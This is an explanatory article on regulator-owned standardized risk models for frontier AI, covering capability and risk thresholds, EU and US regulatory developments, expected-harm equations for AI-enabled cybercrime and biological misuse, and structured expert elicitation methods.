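# Regulator-owned standardized risk models for AI safeguards

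## What a regulator-owned risk model is

A regulator-owned risk model is a set of equations and values, fixed by a public body, that every developer of advanced AI must use to estimate harm from facts about an AI system. The public body decides which routes from the system to a disaster the model includes, how much extra danger a given test score implies, and what loss, in deaths or money, to assign to each disaster. Developers supply measurements that others can check. When the estimate passes a set limit, stronger safeguards become compulsory. Regulators of banks, chemicals and buildings have long used official formulas or factors of this general kind. The nearest case in AI is a group of contracts, worth about €9 million, under which the European Commission is buying risk models and tests for its own use.

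The idea concerns the regulation of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. The worry is that these systems could help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, or could escape human control. Safeguards include tight security around the trained model, filters on its answers and limits on who may use it. They cost money and make the product less useful, so few people want the heaviest ones on every system. A rule therefore needs a trigger, a condition that makes the stronger safeguards compulsory. Setting the trigger early helps because a company that has already built an expensive system has a strong incentive to judge its risks acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives this as one of its arguments for setting such criteria in advance.

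The EU AI Act has a crude trigger of this sort. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations counts as posing "systemic risk", and its provider takes on extra duties. Koessler and colleagues accept training computation as a first filter because a company can measure and forecast it early. They would not use it to decide whether a release goes ahead, because it is a very imperfect guide to danger.

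### Three ways to set the trigger

Suppose a company has trained a system that might help criminals break into hospital networks and hold them to ransom. The company gives it 50 hacking exercises and it solves 32. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

The simplest rule is a capability threshold, which requires stronger safeguards once the system can do a specified thing. If the threshold is 30 exercises solved, for example, this company must adopt the stronger safeguards. An outsider can rerun the exercises to check the result. But nobody can tell from the rule why the threshold is 30 rather than 20 or 45. Whoever chose it made assumptions about who the attackers are and how much the system would help them, and the rule doesn't include those assumptions.

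A second design sets a risk threshold, which is a limit on the likelihood and severity of the harm itself, and leaves the estimating to the developer. The company estimates how many more attacks would succeed because criminals have the system, multiplies by a typical loss, and arrives at $40 million a year. The limit is $100 million, so it need do nothing more. A competitor whose system also solves 32 exercises assumes in good faith that more gangs will try, arrives at $400 million, and has to act. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, sketch a careful version of this design, in which regulators require developers to do the modelling, independent experts audit it, and regulators compare the results with limits set beforehand. This is still an internal model, which the firm builds and runs itself, as large banks do for some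 of their capital requirements.

In the mixed design, the public body owns the model. It fixes the sequence of steps by which a ransomware gang would use the system, a table that converts exercises solved into uplift (the change that access to the system makes to the number, success rate or damage of attacks), and the loss from one successful attack on a hospital. Both companies submit their score of 32, with evidence about who can use the system and what blocks misuse. If that evidence also matches, both get the same answer. A company can dispute the score or the evidence on safeguards, both of which a third party can test. It can also object to the official assumptions about criminals, but it would have to raise that with the public body, and any change would apply to the whole industry.

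| Element | Capability threshold | Developer's estimate against a risk threshold | Official model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat pathways (steps from capability to harm) | Whoever sets the threshold, often without stating them | Developer | Public body |
| Uplift conversion (test score to uplift) | Nobody, explicitly | Developer | Public body |
| Harm values (loss per event) | Nobody, explicitly | Developer | Public body |
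| Test scores | Developer | Developer | Developer, subject to outside checks |
| Safeguard data | Developer | Developer | Developer, subject to outside checks |
| Acceptable level of harm | Implied by where the threshold sits | Public body, or the developer under a voluntary policy | Public body |

The gaps in the first column are the main weakness of capability thresholds. Touzet and colleagues treat a capability score as an input to a risk model, never as its output, because the score often leaves out how attackers behave, which targets they choose and how the harm occurs.

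### How much weight a risk estimate can bear

Other industries set limits on risk itself. Koessler and colleagues cite US aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Limits like these concern the harm people care about. They also let a regulator measure the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit and see whether its rules are far stricter about one than the other.

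Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, and use risk thresholds to help set them. Someone first decides how much risk is acceptable, then builds a risk model and uses it to find the capability at which the estimated risk would cross that limit. The estimate should inform where the capability threshold is set, but not determine it. A company might reasonably keep its existing threshold, even if the estimate implies a different one, if it has good grounds to think the estimate is unreliable. If a company also compares a risk estimate directly with a limit, crossing the limit might require it to notify its board or the regulator, or to run further tests, without automatically triggering a ban.

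Their main reason for stopping there is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, so most estimates have to come from modelling and expert judgement. Rare catastrophes are hard to estimate in any field, and researchers don't understand well why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their systems can do and how customers use them, and governments, which hold intelligence about malicious actors and society's weak points. A company that will face costs if its estimate is high can lower it, with what the paper calls "an added veneer of plausibility". People also disagree about what level of risk is acceptable. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a survey cited in the paper found limits ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country.

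Some of these objections lose force when a public body owns the model. The public body and the developer each supply what they know best. The developer no longer picks the assumptions about attackers, so it cannot bias them in its favor, although it can still lower its test score by putting little effort into capability elicitation, the work of getting a system to show its full ability. An official model would also settle several questions of definition on which honest estimates can diverge, because it can give every company the same time window and the same baseline. Koessler and colleagues note that a 12-month window would leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. They also ask whether the baseline for "added" risk is a world without AI or a world that already contains competitors' systems. If each company may count the systems it expects from its rivals, each can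 use their recklessness to excuse its own.

A regulator would still face a shortage of data, because a public body has no more AI catastrophes to study than a company has. If its model were a binding trigger, the estimate alone would determine the outcome, and Koessler and colleagues thought in 2024 that such estimates were not reliable enough for that. A regulator could stay closer to their advice by using the official model to set capability thresholds for the whole industry, and by revising those thresholds as the estimates improve. They also concede that regulators may need to produce their own estimates to check companies' figures. A regulator that does this is already running a model, and would then have to decide whether the companies' models add anything.

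### What developers' own policies contain

The second design requires developers to state how much risk they accept, which they mostly don't do in their published policies. After the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, twelve companies published safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 weighted criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

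Scores were especially poor on risk tolerance, the maximum risk that a company says it will accept. Meta got 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and nearly all the others fell below 10%. No company expressed its tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. xAI and OpenAI specified a severity but not the probability they would tolerate. xAI named more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, and OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Thresholds in the other frameworks tend to use phrases like "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on tracking outside conditions, such as what attackers can do, that change the risk even when the AI system stays the same.

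The assessment covers written commitments as they stood in 2025, and a company's practice may be better or worse than its commitments. It comes from researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that favours quantified risk management and helped write one of the twelve frameworks, that of the Emirati company G42. But the absence of probabilities does not depend on the scoring, and it would leave a regulator using these frameworks with no stated tolerance to compare an estimate with.

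### The position in December 2026

Laws have started to rely on these documents. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, although what counts as a violation is unclear. The statute, as enacted in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025,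 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damages. The governor signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. These definitions set numerical thresholds only for severity. "Foreseeable and material" is not a probability, so a risk model's output could not be compared with it.

The European Union has gone further towards a risk model of its own. Its AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate AI models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).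 By late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The evaluation unit is small, with a staff of 36 (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

Much of the modelling will therefore come from contractors. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported the tender in spring 2025, worth €9,080,000 and split into six lots. Five each cover one type of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks. The sixth pays for software and infrastructure to test AI agents. Under the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice, contractors on the five risk lots hold workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, risk scenarios and corresponding thresholds.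 They also build evaluation tools that stay private to the Commission, fit existing public tests into the same framework, and write a reference procedure and reporting template for risk assessments.

These are most of the parts of an official model. However, the thresholds in the notice are meant only to inform further work on evaluations. The AI Office could use them in a particular case, since the AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to reduce a risk or restrict a model after an evaluation. That decision would apply to one provider, whereas a trigger in the sense used here would bind every developer as soon as its inputs produced a high enough figure.

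The CBRN lot went to a consortium led by FAR.AI, a nonprofit AI safety research group. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026) lists SecureBio and SaferAI as partners. The subcontractors are Nemesys Insights, Equistamp and GovAI, the institute where Koessler and her co-authors wrote their paper. The forum post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding* gave the lot's budget as €1.8 million, or about €600,000 a year for six organisations over the three-year project. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot, where it will attack models to find their weaknesses. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, is running the sociotechnical work with partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford.

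Other governments have bought smaller pieces of this work. SecureBio had already won a contract for biological evaluations from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (SecureBio, 2026). Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, paid SaferAI £63,542.92 to review the AI Security Institute's risk assessment methods (DSIT, 2025). SaferAI has assessed the companies' frameworks, advised the British government on its methods and is now helping to build the EU's CBRN model, so its assumptions may influence all three.

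The European work is at an early stage. Technopolis began work in January 2026 and will continue until the end of 2028, and FAR.AI announced its three-year project in February 2026. The AI Office can already fine companies, but the models that might help it judge how dangerous their systems are could be two years from completion.

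## From a test score to a figure for expected harm

Most risk models for AI misuse estimate expected harm, which is the average yearly loss from a given kind of attack. The basic equation multiplies three numbers:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this to ransomware gangs that attack small and medium-sized companies. It estimates that, without AI, ten such gangs each make about 200 attempts a year. About 6.4% succeed, and each success costs the victim around $0.8 million in ransom and recovery. The total is $102 million a year.

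An AI system can change any of the three numbers by bringing in new gangs, letting each gang attack more often, helping more attacks succeed, or making each attack more damaging. The modeller therefore runs the equation once with the AI system and once without it, and takes the difference. The modeller does this for every threat pathway, adds up the results, and multiplies the total by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 when anyone can use the system through a public service, and it falls towards zero as access rules and safeguards keep attackers out.

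added harm = exposure factor × sum over pathways of (expected harm with AI − expected harm without AI)

The uplift conversion turns the test score into new values for attempts, chance of success or harm. In an official model, the public body sets both the no-AI values and the conversion.

### Steps, routes and dependence

An attack usually needs several steps. To extort a large company, a gang must get into the network, run its software, gain administrator rights, move to other machines, gather data, copy it out and then do the damage. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the chances of the steps, where each is the chance that the step works given that all the earlier ones did. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, who propose common thresholds for the main AI companies, put chances of between 50% and 90% on these seven steps:

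0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.084

So an attacker with at least a 50% chance of success at every step still fails about eleven times in twelve. AI that helps with one hard step can make the whole attack much more likely to succeed. Raising the 50% step to 100%, for example, would double the attack's chance of success.

Some steps have more than one route. A gang might get in through a phishing email or through an unpatched flaw, and it fails only if both routes fail. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is

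1 − (1 − chance of route A) × (1 − chance of route B)

With invented chances of 30% and 20%, this gives 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the companion paper to the ransomware study, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) add a rule for cases where trying one route rules out the others, for example because the attempt might expose the attacker. The chance is then that of the chosen route. They also note that modellers would normally add a small term for routes nobody has thought of. They omit it for simplicity, which lowers their estimates.

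Multiplying the chances of success at each step gives the wrong answer if the estimates ignore that attackers who succeed at one step are more likely to succeed at the others. Suppose half of all gangs are skilled and always succeed at both of two steps, while the rest always fail at both. Each step succeeds half the time, so multiplying gives 25%, but the true figure is 50%. With seven such steps, multiplying gives less than 1%, while the true figure is still 50%. Estimating each step's chance of success only for attackers who completed the earlier steps avoids this error. Both papers from Murray's group do this for the steps of an attack, but they don't account for the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although more gangs would presumably try if more attacks succeeded.

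Pathways can depend on each other too. One criminal may steal passwords and sell them to a ransomware gang, and a model with a separate pathway for each crime could count the same loss twice. Anterola and colleagues treat their pathways as separate for transparency, but say a mature model should represent the links between them.

One error can also affect the whole calculation. If testers fail to elicit a model's full capability, for example, the score will be too low, and so will every value that depends on it. Murray and colleagues expect uncertainty about elicitation to outweigh all other uncertainties once modellers include it explicitly.

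### A six-step method and nine cyber models

The method paper comes from SaferAI, which leads the risk modelling in the EU's CBRN consortium, according to Anterola and colleagues. The method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios. Each combines a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. The cyber categories allow 560 combinations, so the modellers keep a small set that is plausible, common in past data and likely to benefit from AI.
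2. Build a risk model for each scenario, with the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the steps of the attack and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate all of these without AI, using incident reports, past cases and expert review.
4. Choose indicators of AI capability. These are mostly benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. A benchmark qualifies if current systems don't already score near the maximum, researchers accept it, and its tasks resemble the steps of the attack.
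5. Estimate uplift. Specialists say what value each number would take if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Their answers form the uplift conversion.
6. Combine the estimates. A computer draws a value for each number from the range the specialists gave, runs the equation, and repeats this many times. The result is a spread of possible harms, which supports statements such as "there is a 10% chance that the damage exceeds $1 billion a year".

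In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues built nine risk models this way, ranging from invoice fraud by a lone amateur to espionage by a leading state. They used two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine cybersecurity specialists estimated the uplift for one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight, the researchers used language models prompted to answer as different kinds of specialist.

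Estimated harm was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose further for a hypothetical system able to solve every task in both benchmarks. Estimated harm from amateur invoice fraud rose most, because AI could write personalised emails and gather information on the targets. But in the models, AI did not generally help weak attackers more than strong ones. No single factor among the four (attackers, attempts, success and damage) drove the increase across scenarios. A regulator that looked only at whether AI makes attacks more likely to succeed would therefore miss much of the estimated effect.

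Estimated harm fell in the two exceptions, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The researchers attribute this to the simulated specialists, who thought current AI tools would cause friction for such attackers and who also gave narrower ranges than the no-AI estimates had. The narrower ranges cut off the rare high values that had pulled up the average, so part of the fall reflects the estimating method. A public body could get the same false reassurance if it used different methods for its baseline and its AI case.

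The real and simulated specialists also disagreed. On the one scenario that both estimated, the humans gave much larger increases in total harm, sometimes more than ten times as large. The ranges were wide even within one group. For ransomware against small companies, with the AI of late 2025, the simulated specialists' most likely value was $103 million a year, but their 5th and 95th percentiles were $8.8 million and $1.7 billion. If the limit for this scenario were $1 billion, the system would pass on the most likely value and fail on the 95th percentile, so an official model would have to specify which one counts. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, which seems right given how much the results depend on who made the estimates.

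Three further gaps keep these models from serving as a trigger. They assume that attackers have full use of the AI system, so they include no exposure factor. They also hold defences constant while attackers improve. Finally, the nine scenarios cover only narrow parts of cybercrime, so a regulator couldn't compare their sum with a limit on all cyber harm.

### A worked example: $500 billion of cybercrime

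Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues take $500 billion as their no-AI baseline and split it among ten pathways. For each pathway, they estimate how many extra attempts AI would cause, how many of those would succeed, and the average loss.

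Take ransomware against large companies. The baseline has 50,000 attempts a year, and AI adds 10%, or 5,000. Of these, 60% succeed, at $4 million each, which makes $12 billion. The 60% is a test score. Mythos Preview, a system that Anthropic released in April 2026, completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 runs, and the model uses that rate directly as the chance of success. The full calculation for a system of this ability, open to the public, looks like this:

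| Pathways | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Phishing and common malware | $26.4 billion |
| Business email fraud and ransomware against small companies | $23.25 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $18.0 billion |
| Attacks on hardened organisations, software suppliers, infrastructure and whole nations | $0.25 billion |
| Total | $67.9 billion |

The total covers only the extra attempts. The general equation would also include the benefit to criminals who are already active, since AI raises their chance of success too. If existing attackers in the first three rows succeeded at the same rates as the new ones, the total would more than double, to about $164 billion. Whoever owns the model has to settle questions like whether to include this benefit.

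Now suppose the limit is $1 billion of added harm a year. Dividing $1 billion by $67.9 billion gives 1.5%. The developer would have to show that its access rules and safeguards cut exposure to 1.5% of what open public access would allow. All the dollar figures scale with the baseline, so the permitted exposure depends heavily on which baseline the public body picks:

| No-AI baseline | Added harm under public access | Exposure allowed by a $1 billion limit |
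|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $13.6 billion | 7.4% |
| $500 billion | $67.9 billion | 1.5% |
| $1 trillion | $135.8 billion | 0.74% |

All three baselines lie within the published confidence interval, yet the trigger differs tenfold between the lowest and the highest. A developer whose safeguards cut exposure to 3% would comply under the lowest baseline but break the rule under the other two.

The figures so far are for gross harm. They leave out the help that AI gives defenders, such as finding software flaws so that companies can fix them. Anterola and colleagues test the effect of this help by cancelling part of the added harm in the first two rows of the pathway table, where they judge defensive AI to be most mature. Cancelling a quarter of that added harm lowers the total to $55.5 billion and raises the permitted exposure to 1.8%. Cancelling half gives $43.1 billion and 2.3%, and cancelling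 three-quarters gives $30.7 billion and 3.3%. If defenders cancelled all of it, $18.25 billion would remain and the permitted exposure would be 5.5%. The choice of baseline therefore matters more than the allowance for defence, at least over the ranges they tried.

Under public access, the expected harm from a system as capable as Mythos Preview still exceeds the limit of $1 billion a year at every baseline and with every offset. With the lowest baseline and the full offset, it is $3.65 billion. At the central baseline with no offset, it would fall to the limit only if the assumed percentages of extra attempts were all nearly 70 times too high.

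The verdict on restricted access has much weaker support. If the developer admits only vetted customers, the model gives $0.32 billion at the central baseline and $0.63 billion at the highest, both below the limit. But these results depend on exposure factors for which the authors cite no source. They call these factors their own priors, meaning starting guesses to be replaced by evidence. They say the same of the number of attempts on each pathway, the chances of success, the losses and the extra attempts that AI would cause. They also chose the ten baseline rows to add up to $500 billion, so the large share of harm from phishing and email fraud is an assumption of the model rather than a finding.

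The use of the test score is also open to question. The model puts the chance of breaking into a large company at 60%, but the seven-step chain above puts it at 8.4%. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this sevenfold gap but do not resolve it. Using 8.4% would reduce the $18 billion from attacks on large companies to about $2.5 billion.

Writing all this down lets outsiders find the weak points. For example, the baseline table implies that, without AI, the world suffers about six infrastructure attacks a year that cost $3 billion each, and slightly more than one national-scale attack a year that costs $10 billion. Anyone can compare those numbers with the record of known attacks.

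### An annual total or a single incident

The $1 billion limit in this example comes from California's SB 53, where it applies to a single incident. The model instead adds up a year of losses from millions of separate crimes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the figure only as a rough reference point.

By their own values, the same system exceeds an annual limit by a factor of 68 but would almost never cause the kind of incident that the statute describes. The average phishing success costs $10,000, and only two of the ten pathways, disruption of critical infrastructure and national-scale compromise, have an average loss above $1 billion. Multiplying out the extra attempts and chances of success for those two gives about 0.0026 added incidents a year, or one every 380 years.

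That second figure is probably too low, because the model uses one average loss for each pathway. Attacks through software suppliers average $500 million, and AI adds about one successful attack every three years. Some of those attacks would cost more than $1 billion, but the average doesn't show how many. To apply a single-incident limit, the public body would need an estimate of how losses vary, including the rare extreme cases. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling these extremes separately, since specialists find them hard to judge, and note that decision-makers may prefer the probability of exceeding a given loss to an average.

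The choice also affects which safeguards the rule would require. Fraud and common malware make up most of the annual total, so a developer would reduce its figure fastest by blocking large numbers of unskilled criminals. Under a single-incident limit, a few highly capable attackers matter most, and they are better at getting past identity checks. If the rule is meant to prevent catastrophes, the annual total in this example mostly measures other kinds of harm.

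### Why the biological model gives no number

Anterola and colleagues applied the same equation to biological weapons, with casualties in place of dollars, but stopped before calculating a figure. The equation's structure carries over easily, because an attack is again a chain of stages, some with alternative routes, and AI may raise the chance of success at each stage. The difficulty is determining the inputs.

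Modellers can eventually check cybercrime estimates against data from victims, insurance claims and police reports. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that there is no observed frequency, success rate or typical harm to check against. Specialists can give careful estimates, and a good procedure can make them more consistent, but nobody can test their accuracy. Modellers also can't use the cybercrime shortcut of treating AI's effect as a percentage increase in existing attempts, because any percentage of zero is zero. They have to estimate the absolute number of new attempts, which is harder.

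The available tests are a further obstacle because they mostly measure knowledge and planning, while other stages depend on physical work and hands-on skill. In an invented example, AI raises the chance of success at a knowledge stage from 50% to 100%, but a later practical stage has only a 1% chance. The overall chance doubles but still can't exceed 1%. Once AI systems score near the maximum on the knowledge tests, further improvement in knowledge adds almost nothing to the overall chance, which then depends on stages the tests barely cover. Anterola and colleagues found no biological test that covers every stage, leaves room for higher scores and is widely accepted.

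They warn against relying too much on the low chances of getting through the practical stages. Those chances are temporary, because better design software and laboratory automation could make the stages easier. Where a stage has several possible routes, simply multiplying the probabilities also understates the chance of getting through it. They acknowledge that experts still disagree about whether the stages are independent and how many real alternatives there are.

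They describe a future trigger instead of giving a number. Specialists would estimate AI's effect on each stage of an attack, with ranges, and a simulation would combine the estimates. The trigger would apply if AI multiplied the overall chance of success by a preset factor, perhaps two, in at least one in ten simulated cases, and if the increase came from the stages that currently hold attackers back. Those estimates don't exist yet, though the EU's CBRN consortium is working on them. Until they are ready, a public body that wanted an official biological model would have the equations but no defensible values to put in them, and would have to rely on capability thresholds that it set by judgement.

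### Solving the model backwards

A public body can also run the calculation in reverse, as Koessler and her co-authors suggested for setting capability thresholds. It sets a limit on harm and solves for the test score at which the model reaches that limit. Developers then compare their own score with the published one, without estimating risk themselves. Murray and colleagues outline a related procedure that translates a general limit into a limit for each scenario, then finds how strong the safeguards must be to stay below it. The 1.5% exposure figure above is an example, found by holding the score fixed and solving for exposure.

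Solving for the score exposes a weakness in the cyber example. With the central baseline, the values in Anterola and colleagues reduce to a simple line:

added harm under public access = $49.9 billion + $30 billion × share of test runs completed

A public system that fails every run still has $49.9 billion of added harm, about 50 times the limit, so it triggers the safeguards. A system that completes every run but is open only to vetted customers has $0.42 billion, which is below the limit, and does not trigger them. The test score never changes whether the safeguards are triggered, because it affects only the amount for attacks on large companies. The amounts for phishing, malware, email fraud and small-company ransomware are fixed.

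Anterola and colleagues don't derive their proposed threshold from these figures. They would require stronger safeguards once a system completes the simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, on the grounds that no system had done so before 2026. They say this threshold would stand even if the harm estimates changed. The rule may be sensible, but it is a capability threshold justified by a visible jump in ability, with the risk model as background.

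For the score to matter, the public body would have to link every pathway to a relevant test, or limit the risk model to pathways that already have one. The table below shows the second approach. It assumes that defenders' use of AI cancels all the added harm from phishing, common malware, email fraud and small-company ransomware, and keeps the other values from Anterola and colleagues. Each cell gives the share of test runs an AI system would have to complete for added harm to reach $1 billion a year.

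| Access to the system | $100 billion baseline | $500 billion baseline | $1 trillion baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | 7.5% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Public service | 15.8% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| Public service with safety filters | 29.6% | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Vetted customers only | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

An official rule would contain only one of the three baseline columns. A developer would find the row that matches its evidence on access and read off the score that triggers stronger safeguards. If researchers later revised their estimate of the cost of cybercrime, the public body would recalculate the column, and developers could keep their existing test results.

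The choice of baseline still affects whether a real model exceeds the threshold. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, completed the same simulated attack in 2 of 10 runs, or 20%. With safety filters of the assumed strength, it would stay below the threshold in the first column and exceed it in the other two. Ten runs are too few to be confident in this result, because 2 successes in 10 are consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. A rule with thresholds this close together would have to require many more runs and fix the number in advance.

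## Setting the official uplift and harm values by expert judgement

A public body can take some harm values from records of past attacks. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate that WannaCry, a self-spreading program that encrypted files around the world in 2017, caused about $1 billion of damage, and that NotPetya caused about $10 billion a few weeks later. Records like these still need judgement. One dataset puts the damage from two older worms, SoBig and MyDoom, at more than $60 billion each, and Halstead and Righetti think those figures are far too high, partly because nobody can check how they were calculated.

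Almost no records exist from which to set uplift values. To fill in an uplift conversion, the public body needs to know what attackers would achieve with an AI system of a given ability, often before such a system exists. It therefore has to use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining numerical estimates and their uncertainty from specialists. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, recommend elicitation only where data are missing or unsuitable and more would be hard to get. They also confine it to matters of fact, so a panel can estimate how many hospitals a gang would breach but should not decide how many breaches society should tolerate, which is a political question.

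### The IDEA protocol

Researchers in Australia developed the IDEA protocol in response to government requests for better decisions on biosecurity, and refined it in a US intelligence forecasting tournament that began in 2011. The letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, describe the steps:

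1. Investigate. Each specialist studies the question and answers it privately. For a quantity, the form asks for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident the specialist is (from 50% to 100%) that the truth lies in the range. The extremes come first so that people don't fix on a best guess and then add a little on either side.
2. Discuss. A facilitator shows the panel everyone's estimates. The members compare evidence and clear up different readings of the question, but they don't try to agree.
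3. Estimate. Each specialist privately gives a second, final answer.
4. Aggregate. An analyst combines the final answers mathematically, often with a simple average.

Suppose a specialist's best guess is that AI would get 30 in every 100 gangs past a certain defence, and the specialist is 60% confident that the number is between 20 and 50. Another panel member gives a range with 90% confidence. To compare the two, the analyst can stretch the first range by 90/60, or 1.5 times, on each side of the best guess, which makes it 15 to 60.

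*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) tried the protocol on AI in a two-hour online workshop. Specialists estimated the chance that a criminal group already inside a large company's systems would succeed at one step of an attack, creating and deploying malware. Professional forecasters had put this chance at 25% without AI. The specialists looked at five tasks from the hacking benchmark Cybench, the easiest of which took the fastest human team 7 minutes and the hardest five and a half hours. For each task, they estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest the AI could solve. Their answers form a small uplift conversion, in which the chance of success is 30–35% with the AI systems of the time and 40–65% with a system that could solve the whole benchmark.

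Discussion led at least one specialist, who had read the question differently from the others, to lower an estimate for the easiest task from 75% to 30%. The main disagreement remained. The organisers had split the panel into two groups, and on the fourth task the three remaining members of one group finished between 55% and 60%, while the two in the other both finished at 33%. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a system that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. The second thought that real malware development is messier than isolated puzzles, and that few criminals know how to use AI well. Each group settled on its view during its own discussion, which may have widened the gap.

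These numbers come from very few people. Of twenty specialists invited, seven answered every question, and the researchers then dropped answers from two who had misread the question. The procedure may also have influenced the result. Participants saw the 25% figure before they answered, although Hemming and colleagues advise withholding background information until after the first round because people anchor on it. The tasks also came in order of difficulty, which some participants said led them to raise their estimates each time. A public body could avoid this ordering effect by shuffling the tasks.

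The same group's later ransomware study gave nine specialists more time and added superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, to question their reasoning. Murray and colleagues report that one risk model can take each specialist up to a month of part-time work. To test whether a reviewer would notice bad values, they altered three of the twelve no-AI probabilities, along with the reasons for them, before sending the set to a cybersecurity specialist, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging for baseline values, which reviewers can compare with experience, but nobody has comparable experience of attacks that use a future AI system.

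### Weighting specialists by their record

An IDEA panel often gives every member equal weight. In 1991, the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed a different rule, known as the classical model. Alongside the real questions, the panel answers calibration questions whose answers the analyst knows but the panel doesn't. For each one, specialists give three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

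The three values create four bands. If a specialist judges uncertainty well, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers will fall into them. The analyst measures the mismatch between these expected shares and the actual ones:

mismatch = 2 × number of questions × sum over bands of [actual share × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)]

The accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated specialist would show a mismatch at least this large by chance. The analyst approximates it with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The informativeness score is higher when the specialist's ranges are narrower. Each specialist's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and the analyst may give zero weight to anyone below a minimum accuracy. A specialist whose narrow ranges often miss the true value gets little weight, because the accuracy score falls much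 faster than the informativeness score rises.

In this invented example, three specialists answer ten calibration questions and then estimate how many extra ransomware attempts an AI system would cause each year.

| Specialist | True answers in each band | Accuracy | Informativeness | Weight | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 63.6% | 1,000 |
| B | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 36.1% | 1,500 |
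| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.3% | 5,000 |

Equal weights give 2,500 extra attempts, and performance weights give about 1,190. If 10% of attempts succeed and each success costs $5 million, the added harm is $1.25 billion under equal weights and $0.6 billion under performance weights. With a limit of $1 billion, the developer would need stronger safeguards under equal weights but not under performance weights. The performance weights are also fragile, because A and B differ only in where a single answer fell, yet this cuts the accuracy score from 0.83 to 0.31.

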